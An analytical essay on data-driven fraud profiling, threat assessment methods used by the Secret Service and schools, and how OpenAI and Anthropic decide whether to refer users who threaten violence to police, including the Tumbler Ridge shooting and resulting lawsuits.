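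In May 2026, a Dutch state commission recommended a temporary halt to data-driven profiling in fraud and crime enforcement until the government has safeguards in place. The commission accepted that this would significantly affect government agencies, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). In its final report in June, it warned that sorting people by postcode, education or income can introduce forbidden distinctions without anyone noticing, according to Advalvas' *Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude* (2026). The advice is reasonable for models like Rotterdam's, whose small gain in accuracy came with a good deal of unequal treatment. But a halt would leave staff to choose whom to investigate, and they seem to need auditing too, as suggested by the UWV's fines and Amsterdam's old method, under which staff wrongly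 investigated women more often than men.

### Bank alerts

Banks use transaction monitoring to look for fraud and money laundering. Software compares each payment with a set of rules, the customer's past behaviour and the behaviour of similar customers, and raises an alert when the difference is large enough. An analyst then reads the account history and may ask the customer for an explanation. If the analyst still has grounds for suspicion, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the national financial intelligence unit, a government office that analyses such reports and can pass them to investigators.

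Fraud detectors treat unusual activity as a proxy for dishonesty. A retired couple who sell a caravan for cash will look unusual, and so will a student whose relatives abroad have pooled money to pay her fees. If a bank reports such customers, they generally can't correct the mistake, because many countries forbid banks to reveal that they have filed a report.

The share of reports that prove useful depends heavily on how "useful" is defined. Suppose a unit receives 1,000 reports. Its analysts look into 300 of them, investigators use 60 in a case, and 5 contribute to a conviction. The share of useful reports is 30%, 6% or 0.5%, depending on which of these counts as useful. The first figure is too high, because looking into a report may reveal nothing. The last is probably too low, because a report can help investigators trace money without appearing in court, or can become valuable years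 later when another bank reports the same account. The proportion of alerts that a bank turns into reports is a worse measure than any of these, because it shows only how often the bank's analysts thought its software's alerts were worth reporting.

Banks also have a reason to report too much, because a regulator is more likely to punish a missed case than a needless report. In 2026 the EU's anti-money-laundering authority consulted on draft guidelines for continuously monitoring customers. The Dutch campaign group Privacy First (2026) responded by calling for a ban on automated risk profiling by banks. A ban would spare many innocent customers, but banks process far too many payments for people to check them all. A less drastic step would be to require banks and intelligence units to publish what became of the reports, using the same definition everywhere.

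### Ranking cases by expected loss

Agencies could also look for evidence of capacity. They could ask how much money could leave before the next check, whether one person controls several accounts or claims, whether the method would work again, and whether money has gone to anyone already caught in a fraud. Most of these are easier to verify than a person's honesty. An investigator can combine them with the evidence of intent by calculating:

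Expected loss = chance of deliberate fraud × money at risk

In this invented example, software trained on past paperwork errors assigns the suspicion score, and the chance of fraud comes from following up similar earlier cases.

| Case | Suspicion score | Chance of fraud | Money at risk in a year | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parent has not signed a childcare contract and has paid a bill late | 90 | 5% | €8,000 | €400 |
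| A worker's wages do not match his benefit claim | 70 | 15% | €6,000 | €900 |
| An agent files perfect claims for 60 families, and the money goes to one bank account | 20 | 4% | €480,000 | €19,200 |

The suspicion score ranks the parent first and the agent last, but ranking by expected loss reverses the order. Although the 4% is a guess, the agent would stay first unless the chance of fraud fell below about 0.2% (€900 divided by €480,000).

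Expected loss can show an investigator where to look first, but it does not justify punishing anyone. The agent is 96% likely to be honest, and freezing the account would cut off 60 families. A sensible investigator would first phone a few of them to ask whether they had applied and were receiving the money. The calculation also leaves out the harm an investigation does to innocent people, which for a poor family can be much greater than the sum in dispute.

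Under the Dutch €3,000 rule, the tax office treated the size of a parent's debt as evidence of what the parent had intended. This misused the amount, which is relevant to how much the state might lose.

### When organised fraud looks ordinary

A serious objection to all such scoring is that organised fraudsters take care to look ordinary. They have more practice with the forms than an honest parent does, and any stolen identities they use belong to real people with unremarkable histories. A detector trained on paperwork errors may even score them as lower risk than their victims.

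Michigan's experience in the pandemic gives the objection some support. The state's unemployment agency paid up to $8.5 billion on suspected fraudulent claims between March 2020 and September 2021 (Michigan Public, 2021), about 400 times the $20.8 million that the state had set out to refund after the MiDAS review. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) later told auditors that MiDAS could be used to judge fraud on pandemic claims only over issues such as pay or availability for work. It was not programmed to determine whether a claimant had lied about eligibility for the special pandemic benefit or submitted false documents. It is unclear how much of the loss this gap explains, because the agency was also handling an unprecedented number of claims.

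The same report estimated that the agency had avoided paying another $43.7 billion in fraudulent claims. If both estimates are right, it blocked about 84% of the attempted fraud by dollar value. But estimates of prevented fraud deserve some scepticism, because some blocked claims may have come from honest people who gave up.

Random audits are one answer to the objection, because a fraudster cannot avoid them by looking ordinary. But they are weak against a small ring. If 60 of a city's 30,000 claims belong to one scheme and auditors check 1,000 at random, they will check about two of the 60. Each may look like an isolated case, or pass if its documents are good enough.

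Network analysis can help at that point by showing which claims share a bank account, phone number, address or device. Investigators look for clusters that family life would not explain. A ring can make each claim look normal, but it still has to collect the money, which is harder to do without leaving a link. Once a random audit has exposed one false claim, the shared account can lead investigators to the other 59. Some clusters will be innocent, and investigators need to count them as carefully as the guilty ones. A debt adviser, for example, may handle money for dozens of clients, and a shelter may be the address of dozens of residents.

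The links also have to be real connections between people. Amnesty reports that when the Dutch tax office received a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, it investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Officials reasoned that a shared nationality could be a sign of organised abuse. At most 2.5% of those applicants were in the original alert, and the other 5,900 or so were investigated because of their nationality.

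## How do threat assessors tell making a threat from posing one?

The Dutch tax office investigated thousands of people because they shared a nationality with a group of suspects. Threat assessors try to avoid this mistake by starting from what one person has said and done. Threat assessment is a structured inquiry into whether a particular person is moving towards an attack and could carry it out. The US Secret Service developed the method, and employers and schools have since adapted it.

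A person makes a threat by expressing an intent to harm someone, and poses a threat by acting to start or advance a plan to harm them. Fein, Vossekuil and Holden (1995), in *Threat Assessment*, pointed out that many people who make threats do not pose one, and that some people who do pose one never threaten anyone. People make threats for many reasons, only some of which involve "intention or capacity to commit a violent act". Assessors therefore look into every threat, but they also open cases without one.

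*Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 2000), a guide for police, gives the example of a man serving several life sentences who writes to his state's governor, threatening to kill him. The man has murdered three people, so he is plainly dangerous. But he is in a maximum-security prison, and he may have written the letter to get a transfer or gain status among the other prisoners.

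In the opposite case, a young man at an anti-abortion protest in Massachusetts in April 1993 told the organiser that the murderer of an abortion doctor was a hero. The remark was alarming, but it was not a threat. She mentioned him to a police officer that day. Fein and colleagues identify him as John Salvi, whom prosecutors charged after a gunman killed two people and wounded five at two clinics in December 1994.

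### The 83 attackers and near-attackers

Much of the evidence for the distinction comes from the Secret Service's Exceptional Case Study Project, which covered all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent person in the United States between 1949 and 1996. Those who came close seemed to be preparing an attack and might have gone through with it if nobody had intervened, for example by taking a weapon to a place where they expected to find the target. Researchers collected every available court, police, social services and mental health record and interviewed 24 of the 83, according to the guide's first edition (Fein and Vossekuil, 1998). Presidents were the targets in 25 of the 74 incidents, and film, sports and media celebrities in 14.

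None of the 43 people who carried out an attack had sent the target a direct threat beforehand. Of all 83, fewer than one in ten had directly threatened the target or told the police, so screening the targets' mail for threats would have missed nearly all of them. But two-thirds had said or written something that suggested they were considering an attack, usually to relatives, friends or colleagues, or in a diary.

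The researchers found no useful profile. The 83 people they studied were between 16 and 73 years old, almost half had attended college, and few had been arrested for violent crimes. Vossekuil, Borum and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Preventing Targeted Violence Against Judicial Officials and Courts* with the case of Sara Jane Moore, who shot at President Ford in 1975. The accepted profile of an assassin at the time was a slightly built, unemployed, foreign-born man aged 20 to 40. Moore was a stocky American accountant in her mid-forties with a son.

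The 83 were more alike in how they prepared. Most had taken several of the steps an attack requires, such as choosing a target, finding out where the target would be, getting a weapon and studying the security.

### An assessment, step by step

The U.S. Secret Service, in *National Threat Assessment Center*, says it aims to identify, assess and manage people who have "the interest and ability to mount attacks" on those it protects. Interest and ability correspond roughly to intent and capacity. The guide's questions cover both, as one of Vossekuil and colleagues' cases shows. A nurse in San Diego lost custody of her daughter, and several courts dismissed her claims that officials had violated her rights. In June 1996, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear her case.

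| What assessors ask about | Evidence of | What they could learn about the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Intent | She wanted a court to deal with her grievance. |
| Communications | Intent | She reportedly told colleagues that she would shoot the justices and the clerk if the Court refused her case. |
| Interest in past attacks | Intent | She wrote to the Court that only acts like the Oklahoma City bombing bring change. |
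| Planning and approach | Both | She moved across the country, found work near Washington and visited the Court at least twice. |
| Weapons | Mainly capacity | She signed up for shooting lessons. |
| Ability to organise | Capacity | She had held down a job, represented herself in court and arranged the move. |
| Stress and protective factors | Mainly intent | She had lost her daughter and her legal cases. Her work may have been a steadying influence. |
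| What people nearby have seen | Both | Her colleagues saw her preparing to move and were frightened. |

Investigators then check what they have heard. They look for receipts, travel records and witnesses, and they avoid asking a relative whether the person is "the type" to attack somebody. They also check the source of a report, because a prisoner may sign another inmate's name to a threatening letter to get that inmate into trouble.

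Next, assessors ask whether the facts are consistent with an attack, and whether the person is moving towards one or away from it. Vossekuil and colleagues emphasize the shooting lessons because the lessons marked a shift from an idea to action. Under the guide, if someone has only shown an odd interest in a public figure, the investigator presumes that the person is harmless and looks for facts that contradict this. If the person's preparations involve a weapon, the investigator instead presumes an interest in attacking and tries to rule it out.

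An interview can provide information and give an angry person a chance to be heard, but it can also make matters worse. Fein and colleagues warn that a suicidal stalker might take an interview as a sign that time is running out and act sooner. If assessors conclude that someone poses a threat, they warn the target and draw up a plan, which may include regular meetings, psychiatric treatment or prosecution. They close the case when they can document what has changed.

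The FBI arrested the nurse, and a court convicted her of threatening the chief justice. She had made a threat and, on this analysis, posed one too, though nobody knows whether she would have fired a shot. Vossekuil and colleagues wrote up her case after the conviction, so it illustrates the method but doesn't test it. Most of the useful facts came from outside her letter, and a chatbot company deciding whether to report a user would have few such facts.

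### Passing and serious threats in schools

Schools hear too many threats to investigate each one like this. *The Virginia Student Threat Assessment Guidelines* cites a survey of 9,487 pupils that found more than half of the secondary-school boys said they had threatened someone with violence in the past year. Psychologist Dewey Cornell and colleagues at the University of Virginia therefore developed a quicker procedure in 2001, now called the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines. Cornell has a financial interest in the guidelines and is an author of most of the research on them.

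*Overview of the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines (CSTAG)* (Cornell, 2020) explains how a team of school staff sorts threats. The team usually includes an administrator, a mental health professional and a school police officer. They interview the pupil who made the threat and any witnesses, and write down exactly what the pupil said. If the pupil meant no harm and can explain or apologise convincingly, the threat is "transient" and the assessment ends. Any other threat is "substantive", including one the team is unsure about. When a threat is substantive, the school warns the intended victim and takes precautions.

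A substantive threat is "serious" if it is to hit or fight someone, and "very serious" if it is to kill, rape or badly injure someone. A very serious threat leads to a mental health screening, a police investigation and a written safety plan.

The training slides *Why Our Schools Need Behavioral Threat Assessment and How It Works* (Cornell, 2025) apply the categories to different versions of a case in which a boy named Ben has reportedly said he will kill a classmate, Caleb. If Ben was talking about a video game, there was no threat. If he was angry about a basketball match and is sorry, the threat was transient. If he expects a fight unless Caleb stops taunting him, the threat was serious. In the last version, Ben denies everything, but the two boys belong to rival gangs and there is a rumour that Ben has a gun.

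The categories mostly sort threats by intent and by how bad the threatened act would be. Capacity matters indirectly, as when assessors treat a knife in a pupil's bag as a sign that he means what he said. A pupil who seriously wants to blow up the school but has no idea how would still be a "very serious" case. This makes sense for a school, because the pupil needs help whatever his abilities, but "very serious" is not an estimate of how likely an explosion is.

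### How many threats pupils carry out

Studies of the guidelines give very different figures for how often pupils act on their threats. The figures come from the University of Virginia's *VA Student Threat Assessment Guidelines Research*; a trial described by Cornell and Lovegrove (2012) in *Student Threat Assessment as a Method of Reducing Student Suspensions*; an evidence review by Daviess (2026) in *BTAM*; and *Student attacks following a school threat assessment* (2026).

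| Study | Cases | Carried out or attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Field test in 35 Virginia schools | 188 | None found |
| Memphis schools | 209 | None detected |
| Randomised trial in 40 schools | 201 | 7 (3%) |
| Records from 339 Virginia schools | 844 | 2.5% |
| Records from Florida, 2020–21 | 621 | 17% |
| Records from 1,692 Florida schools | 14,126 | 10.9% |

Some of the variation probably comes from how schools define and record an attack. In the first field test, researchers asked principals whether pupils had carried out their threats, and principals may not hear about every shove. Few of the attacks did much harm. Daviess reports that in a study of 166 schools in five states, 234 cases involved an attempted attack. Staff or others averted 57 of the attempts, and seven caused serious injury.

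The team's judgement predicts attacks. In the two largest studies, pupils attempted an attack after 7–8% of transient threats, 22–33% of serious ones and 29–30% of very serious ones. Some kind of attempted attack therefore follows about three in ten threats labelled substantive. That makes the label far more accurate than Baltimore County's gun alerts, although fights are much more common in schools than guns.

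Teams also miss many of the pupils who go on to attempt violence. In Cornell's slides, 64% of about 22,300 Florida cases from 2021–22 were transient and 18% were substantive. In 1,000 such cases, the 640 transient threats would lead to about 45 to 50 attempted attacks and the 180 substantive ones to about 60. Roughly 40% of the attempted attacks would therefore come from pupils whose threats the team had judged transient. Daviess concludes that teams correctly identified most of the pupils who went on to attempt violence, which is true, but only by a small margin. Some of the misses may not be errors of judgement, since a pupil who didn't mean a threat when making it can still get into a fight months later.

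In 2013, a student at Arapahoe High School in Colorado killed another student and himself after a school team had rated him a "low-level risk". Daviess reports that the team had not considered all the available information and did too little to follow up its safety plan.

Assessors also disagree with one another. When raters classified 148 written cases as transient or substantive, they agreed on 70% of them (kappa = 0.53). In *Behavioral threat assessment and equity in exclusionary school discipline*, Cornell, Maeng and colleagues (2025) found that discipline largely followed this label among about 19,000 Florida students. Black and Hispanic students were slightly more likely than white students to be suspended, but no more likely to be expelled.

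### Effects on suspensions

The randomised trial is the strongest study of the guidelines' effects. One school district trained staff in 20 randomly chosen schools and made another 20 wait a year for the training. Pupils made threats at about the same rate in both groups.

| Response to the threat | Trained schools (100 pupils) | Waiting schools (101 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term suspension | 25% | 49% |
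| Move to an alternative school | 4% | 20% |
| Counselling | 56% | 25% |
| Meeting with parents | 75% | 55% |

Cornell and Lovegrove write that pupils in the trained schools were about one-third as likely to receive a long suspension. That figure is an odds ratio. Based on the percentages, they were about half as likely, which is still a large effect. But the staff who took the training also decided on suspensions, so the trial shows that they followed the training but doesn't show that anyone was safer.

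Only seven pupils carried out their threats, too few to compare the two groups. A trial would need about 1,100 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in attacks from 4% to 2%, and nearly 16,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a halving of serious injuries from 0.3%.

Evidence from outside the trial is mixed. In 23 high schools that adopted the guidelines, long suspensions fell from 8.2 to 3.9 per 1,000 students, while the rate in 26 comparison schools stayed at 10.9. But the adopting schools had chosen the programme and may have wanted to suspend fewer students anyway. Daviess cites a 2025 survey of 121 Californian high schools in which greater use of threat assessment did not reduce suspensions. Even where schools use threat assessment widely, it often ends in punishment. In a large Virginia study, 43% of assessed students received out-of-school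 suspensions, as did 26% in Florida.

Texas Appleseed (2023), an advocacy group, found that Texas districts were carrying out incomplete assessments that mostly led to punishment and police referrals. Cornell answers in EdSurge's *Schools Are Desperate to Stop Violence. Will These New Guidelines Help?* (2024) that schools use the term "threat assessment" for many different practices, some with no evidence behind them. That is a fair defence of the guidelines, but it does less to help pupils whose schools carry out assessments badly.

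### Studying only the attackers

The Exceptional Case Study Project had no comparison group. More than half of the 83 people it studied had gone through a major upheaval in the previous year, such as a divorce or the loss of a job. Millions of people who never attack anyone also go through such upheavals, and without knowing the share of non-attackers who do, nobody can work out a likelihood ratio.

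Few attackers had made a direct threat, so a system that waits for threats will miss most attackers. Fein and Vossekuil also use this finding to call it a myth that people who make direct threats are the most likely to attack, but it does not establish that threats are poor evidence. Suppose that 8% of attackers and 0.1% of other people had directly threatened a public figure. A threat would then multiply the odds of an attack by 80, even though most attackers had made none and most people who made threats were harmless.

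A study with a comparison group gives the distinction better support. *An epidemiological assessment of problematic contacts to members of Congress* found that people who went on to approach a member were less likely to have used threatening language than those who did not approach. However, the study looked at approaches rather than attacks, and everyone in it had already made worrying contact, so threats could still help to distinguish such people from the general public.

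Findings from small samples of attackers can also become outdated. Notoriety was one of the eight motives Fein and Vossekuil identified, and many of the 83 people they studied had craved attention. A later study of 58 people who attacked public figures between 1995 and 2015 found almost no desire for fame, according to a co-author in Ontic's *Public Figure Attackers in the United States, 1995-2015*.

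Intervention also makes it hard to know who would otherwise have attacked, as it does when police act on a flag. Fein and Vossekuil acknowledge that a quick response may have stopped many people who made threats. *How do schools support students after a behavioral threat assessment?* (Maeng, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of 23,134 assessed students in Florida received services, which may have prevented some attacks.

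It is also becoming harder to compare schools that have threat assessment teams with schools that don't. Campus Safety's *97% of Schools Have Behavioral Threat Assessment and Management Teams* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,746 American principals, which found that almost every school or district now has a team or an equivalent. Researchers could still randomly assign teams to different methods, such as checking every transient case again after a month.

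### Prevention and prediction

Practitioners reply that the critics are judging threat assessment by the wrong standard. A Secret Service report quoted by Courthouse News says these programmes "are not designed to predict who will become violent", but to find people who need intervention. Vossekuil and colleagues put prevention ahead of accurate prediction. They add that attacks on judges are so rare that most people who fit any profile of an attacker will never carry one out, so investigators have to work from the facts of each case. They concede that their own method is not backed by comprehensive research on attacks against judges.

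The reply is persuasive when the intervention is a talk with a counsellor, but less so when it is an arrest or a long suspension. Deciding whom to investigate also requires some prediction, and Fein and Vossekuil's guide itself describes an investigation as partly an effort to predict specific violence.

The Secret Service still looks for both intent and capability. According to Police1's *How the Secret Service investigates threats before they become attacks*, investigators first compare a new threat with past cases in an internal database. They then search criminal and intelligence records, get information from social media companies, and interview doctors, local police, and others who know the person who made the threat. Local officers can often tell whether a threat came from someone who was drunk or in a mental health crisis.

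This takes time, and the agency's threat cases have risen by more than 40% this year. One of Police1's examples is an Illinois suspect whom the Secret Service and a local SWAT team arrested over a video saying that President Trump should be executed. The article does not mention a weapon, a plan or any attempt to get near the president.

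## What happened when chatbot companies had to judge threats of violence?

A chatbot company usually has only what the user typed to judge how dangerous someone is, while the Secret Service can also interview a suspect's doctor. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, still have to decide which conversations to report to the police. In one case, OpenAI decided not to report a user who carried out a mass shooting about eight months later.

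### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Her conversations were about gun violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which draws on the *Guardian*. OpenAI considered telling the police but decided only to ban the account. Its vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), later wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

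On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, shot dead her mother and stepbrother at home. She then went to her former school, where she killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 before killing herself. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account. The company had a system for detecting banned users who return, but it had not detected her.

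The detector worked in June 2025, and the reviewers correctly applied the company's rules on violent content. The false negative came at the last step, the decision about whether to refer the case to the police. British Columbia's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders overruled them. The lawsuit attributes this claim to whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. The claim remains an allegation, but it is compatible with O'Leary's letter, since staff can recommend a referral that the company's threshold does not require.

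Part of the difficulty is the requirement that a threat be "imminent". The attack was months away, so anyone who concluded in June that it was not imminent may have been right. This requirement misses people whom the detector flags early, when there is the most time to help them. A school's threat assessment team can keep such a case open and talk to the pupil again. OpenAI's ban, by contrast, stopped the company from seeing what she wrote on that account and did not affect her access to a gun.

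The police could have investigated that access. If officers had any record of guns at her address, a referral would have let them combine that evidence of means with the signs of intent OpenAI had seen.

### Target, means and timing

Gizmodo reported that an earlier version of OpenAI's rule let a human reviewer tell the police about a user who posed an imminent threat to others. O'Leary wrote in her letter that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user may never discuss the "target, means, and timing" of planned violence with ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025. The letter does not quote the old criteria, but the change suggests that reviewers had given considerable weight to whether a user stated those three things.

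OpenAI began refining the criteria with mental health, behavioural and police experts "several months" before the letter, possibly before the shooting. If the new criteria were in force by then, reviewing old bans might have identified Van Rootselaar's account. In the letter, OpenAI promises to improve its detection of returning users and to check the detector's thresholds regularly, but not to re-examine accounts it banned under the old rule.

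Under the old approach, a reviewer could establish only whether a user had talked about means, a named target or a date. These signs seem to cover capacity as well as intent, since means are one of the four parts of capacity, a named target may indicate access, and a date may indicate opportunity. But someone who lives in a house with guns has no particular reason to mention them to a chatbot, and people can also claim to have guns when they don't.

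A chat is better evidence of some parts of capacity than others. Questions can reveal a lack of skill, since few people bother to fake ignorance. A detailed account of where the target goes and when is fairly good evidence of access, and police can check it. The Florida analyst gave such an account of his former girlfriend. Claims about weapons are much weaker evidence unless something outside the chat supports them.

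Detail can also be evidence of intent. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), citing *USA Today*, reports that an officer who read two months of the analyst's messages saw signs of repeated rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. OpenAI therefore had a sensible reason to look for a target, means and timing, but it would be a mistake to treat their absence as reassuring.

Suppose that, among users who write about violence, 30% of the dangerous ones and 3% of the harmless ones state all three. A message that states all three then multiplies the odds of danger by 10, while one that leaves something out multiplies them by about 0.7 (70% divided by 97%), which barely changes them. These percentages are invented, but the result will be similar whenever most dangerous users leave something out.

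Some messages look suspicious only after a crime. 环球时报's *韩国男子与Claude聊天扬言炸Anthropic公司，惊动FBI* (2026) describes a South Korean investigation into a series of killings with drugs. The suspect had asked ChatGPT about the fatal risks of combining medication with alcohol. Police treated the question as an important clue that the killings were deliberate, but before anyone had died, it would have looked like a question from a worried patient.

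The new criteria let OpenAI refer people to the police even when it knows almost nothing about their means to commit violence. This is reasonable if the police then check for themselves, since they can visit a person's home, unlike a chatbot company.

### Five people the companies reported

The most recent case shows how a threat can be checked. On 24 November 2026, a man in his forties in Namyangju, South Korea, told Claude that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives by freight. Anthropic gave the message and his user information to the FBI, which contacted the South Korean police. Officers went to his home to check whether he had explosives or "other hazardous materials", according to *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026), an AFP report published by New Vision.

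The police found no explosives. 김 (2026), in *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?*, reports that the man said he had been angry about one of Claude's answers and was swearing as a joke. A special police unit had been standing by, but the officers judged that he posed no danger and closed the matter on the spot. The referral was a false positive, and the police discovered this in one visit because they checked whether he had the means to cause harm instead of debating what he had meant. However, they arrived eight days after the message, and a man who had explosives could have mailed them by then.

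In Brazil, a mistaken referral could have done much more harm. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the arrest of a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo state, citing a Kyrgyz news site that drew on the BBC. The authorities accused him of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which informed Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

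The lawyer also objects that OpenAI handed over only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The police in the Florida analyst's case had only his side of the conversation too. Without the replies, a reader might not know whether "I would use the rifle" was an unprompted statement or an answer to a chatbot that had asked what a character in a story would do next. The replies could also show whether the chatbot had calmed the user down or encouraged him.

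Anthropic's other two cases both involved claims about guns. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that on a Friday afternoon in August, a Claude user claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man later told *The San Francisco Standard* that he had been joking. A spokesperson described Anthropic's response as its safeguards "working as intended", although more than three days is a long time if the threat is real.

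Six weeks later, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she would shoot up the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the following night that she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her at home (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*), and she faces a second-degree felony charge (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). The sheriff said she told investigators she used Claude as a diary. This account comes largely from the arrest report, and Anthropic had not confirmed its part in the case when Tech Times UK published *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026).

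| Person and company | Evidence of means | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst in Florida (OpenAI) | His claim to have bought three guns. His lawyer said he owned none. | Guilty plea and eight years' probation, with no felony conviction recorded |
| Farmer in Brazil (OpenAI) | None in Rijo's account | 54 days in custody, then release with a tag. His lawyer denies guilt. |
| Man in San Francisco (Anthropic) | His claim to have bought a rifle | No arrest or charge as of 4 September |
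| Woman in Florida (Anthropic) | Her message that she had a new gun | Felony charge |
| Man in South Korea (Anthropic) | His threat to send explosives. Police found none. | Police closed the matter |

In four of the five cases, the user supplied the evidence that they had the means to carry out violence. These cases are not a reliable guide to how often such claims are true, because journalists hear mostly about arrests and odd stories. A referral that led to a quiet conversation and some psychiatric help probably never reached a newspaper.

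The Florida analyst's case is the best argument for referrals in this group, because the police used the chat only as a lead and did not have to rely on their interpretation of it. Officers went to check that his former girlfriend was safe, and she had saved screenshots of many of his messages. Prosecutors charged him with aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill, and a telephone offence.

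### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals" between July and September, or about two a day. The company gave no earlier figure, so outsiders cannot tell how much the number has grown since it loosened its criteria.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the total comes without a breakdown. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not say, among other things, which countries and agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to specific people, or how many led to arrests or charges. OpenAI also did not give the number of users or conversations behind the total. O'Leary mentions "hundreds of millions of users" in the letter. If the number were 500 million, OpenAI would have referred about one user in 2.5 million during the quarter. That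 is a very small share, but it does not show whether OpenAI referred the right users.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, and 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse. OpenAI should be able to publish a similar count of violence referrals, by country and type of threat, without identifying anybody.

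The company wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories as evidence. One was about the Brazilian farmer, whose guilt is in dispute. He left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so he was arrested in June and cannot be among the 200 or so people referred in the third quarter. The other story was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Stalking can be very dangerous, but two news stories are weak evidence for a claim about hundreds of referrals.

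OpenAI has promised more information in a Community Safety Report, which it plans to publish every six months. The first edition, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. It is supposed to include data and anonymised examples, but Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referral counts by country or the number of banned accounts.

The most useful addition OpenAI could make is to report, for each referral, whether police located the person, already knew of a danger, and found a weapon or other evidence of a plan. Suppose they found such evidence in 20 of 200 cases. The referrals' precision as warnings of violence would then be at least 10%, although all 200 messages might have been threats that broke OpenAI's rules. The company may not have this information, since police do not always tell whoever reported a threat how the case ended, but it could ask for it when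 making a referral.

Data on the outcomes of referrals would still not cover the cases OpenAI missed. To study those, OpenAI could start with known attackers, as it did after Tumbler Ridge, and publish how many of them its system had flagged and how many the company had referred. Those counts would show at which step the company misses dangerous cases.

Anthropic has disclosed less about its process. Brinsa criticises the company because its policies cover what it may do with a conversation but not who decides, how quickly, by what threshold, or what happens to alarming conversations that fall short of a referral. Brinsa does not argue that Anthropic should have stayed silent in San Francisco or Florida. Days after the San Francisco messages, security guards reportedly stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said that an executive would be killed.

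Chatbot companies have a reason to withhold the exact signals that meet their threshold, because a careful attacker could use a detailed rule to stay just below it. But they could still tell the public how long a review usually takes, who signs off on a referral, and how many conversations reviewers considered and dismissed.

### Steps short of calling the police

OpenAI states that most bans, including those for violence, remain between the company and the user and do not involve the police. The October announcement added some intermediate steps. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account.

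Ending a chat is a reasonable response to weak evidence because it does little harm if the system is wrong. A novelist who loses a conversation about a murder will be annoyed, but she won't be detained. But a user who really is fixated may go elsewhere, and then the company can't calm them down or notice if their threats become more specific.

OpenAI will also give less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons the attackers used and how they obtained them, "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". For users it believes to be under 18, it will withhold practical information about weapons and security systems even when their chats show no sign of violent intent. These rules don't require judging intent because they limit how much the chatbot adds to anyone's capacity to do harm. Historians and curious teenagers will learn less from the chatbot as a result, and the benefit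 depends on how much the information would have helped an attacker who could look for it elsewhere.

Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence, if the parent's account is linked to the teenager's. This seems promising because a parent often knows whether there is a gun in the house and whether the child can reach it. However, the alerts reach only families that have linked their accounts, and a parent may be slow to believe the alert or may be in danger too.

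### The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge

Families of the victims filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in federal court in northern California. In September 2026, another 30 plaintiffs sued, including teachers and people who were students at the school on the day of the shooting (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* puts the total at 37 claims. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new lawsuits on OpenAI's decision to withdraw from mediation, which he called inexcusable (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*).

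OpenAI has filed dozens of motions asking the court to dismiss the cases brought by victims and families, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). Three days after that report, British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman for failing to notify the authorities, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026). The province is seeking damages to cover costs such as a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

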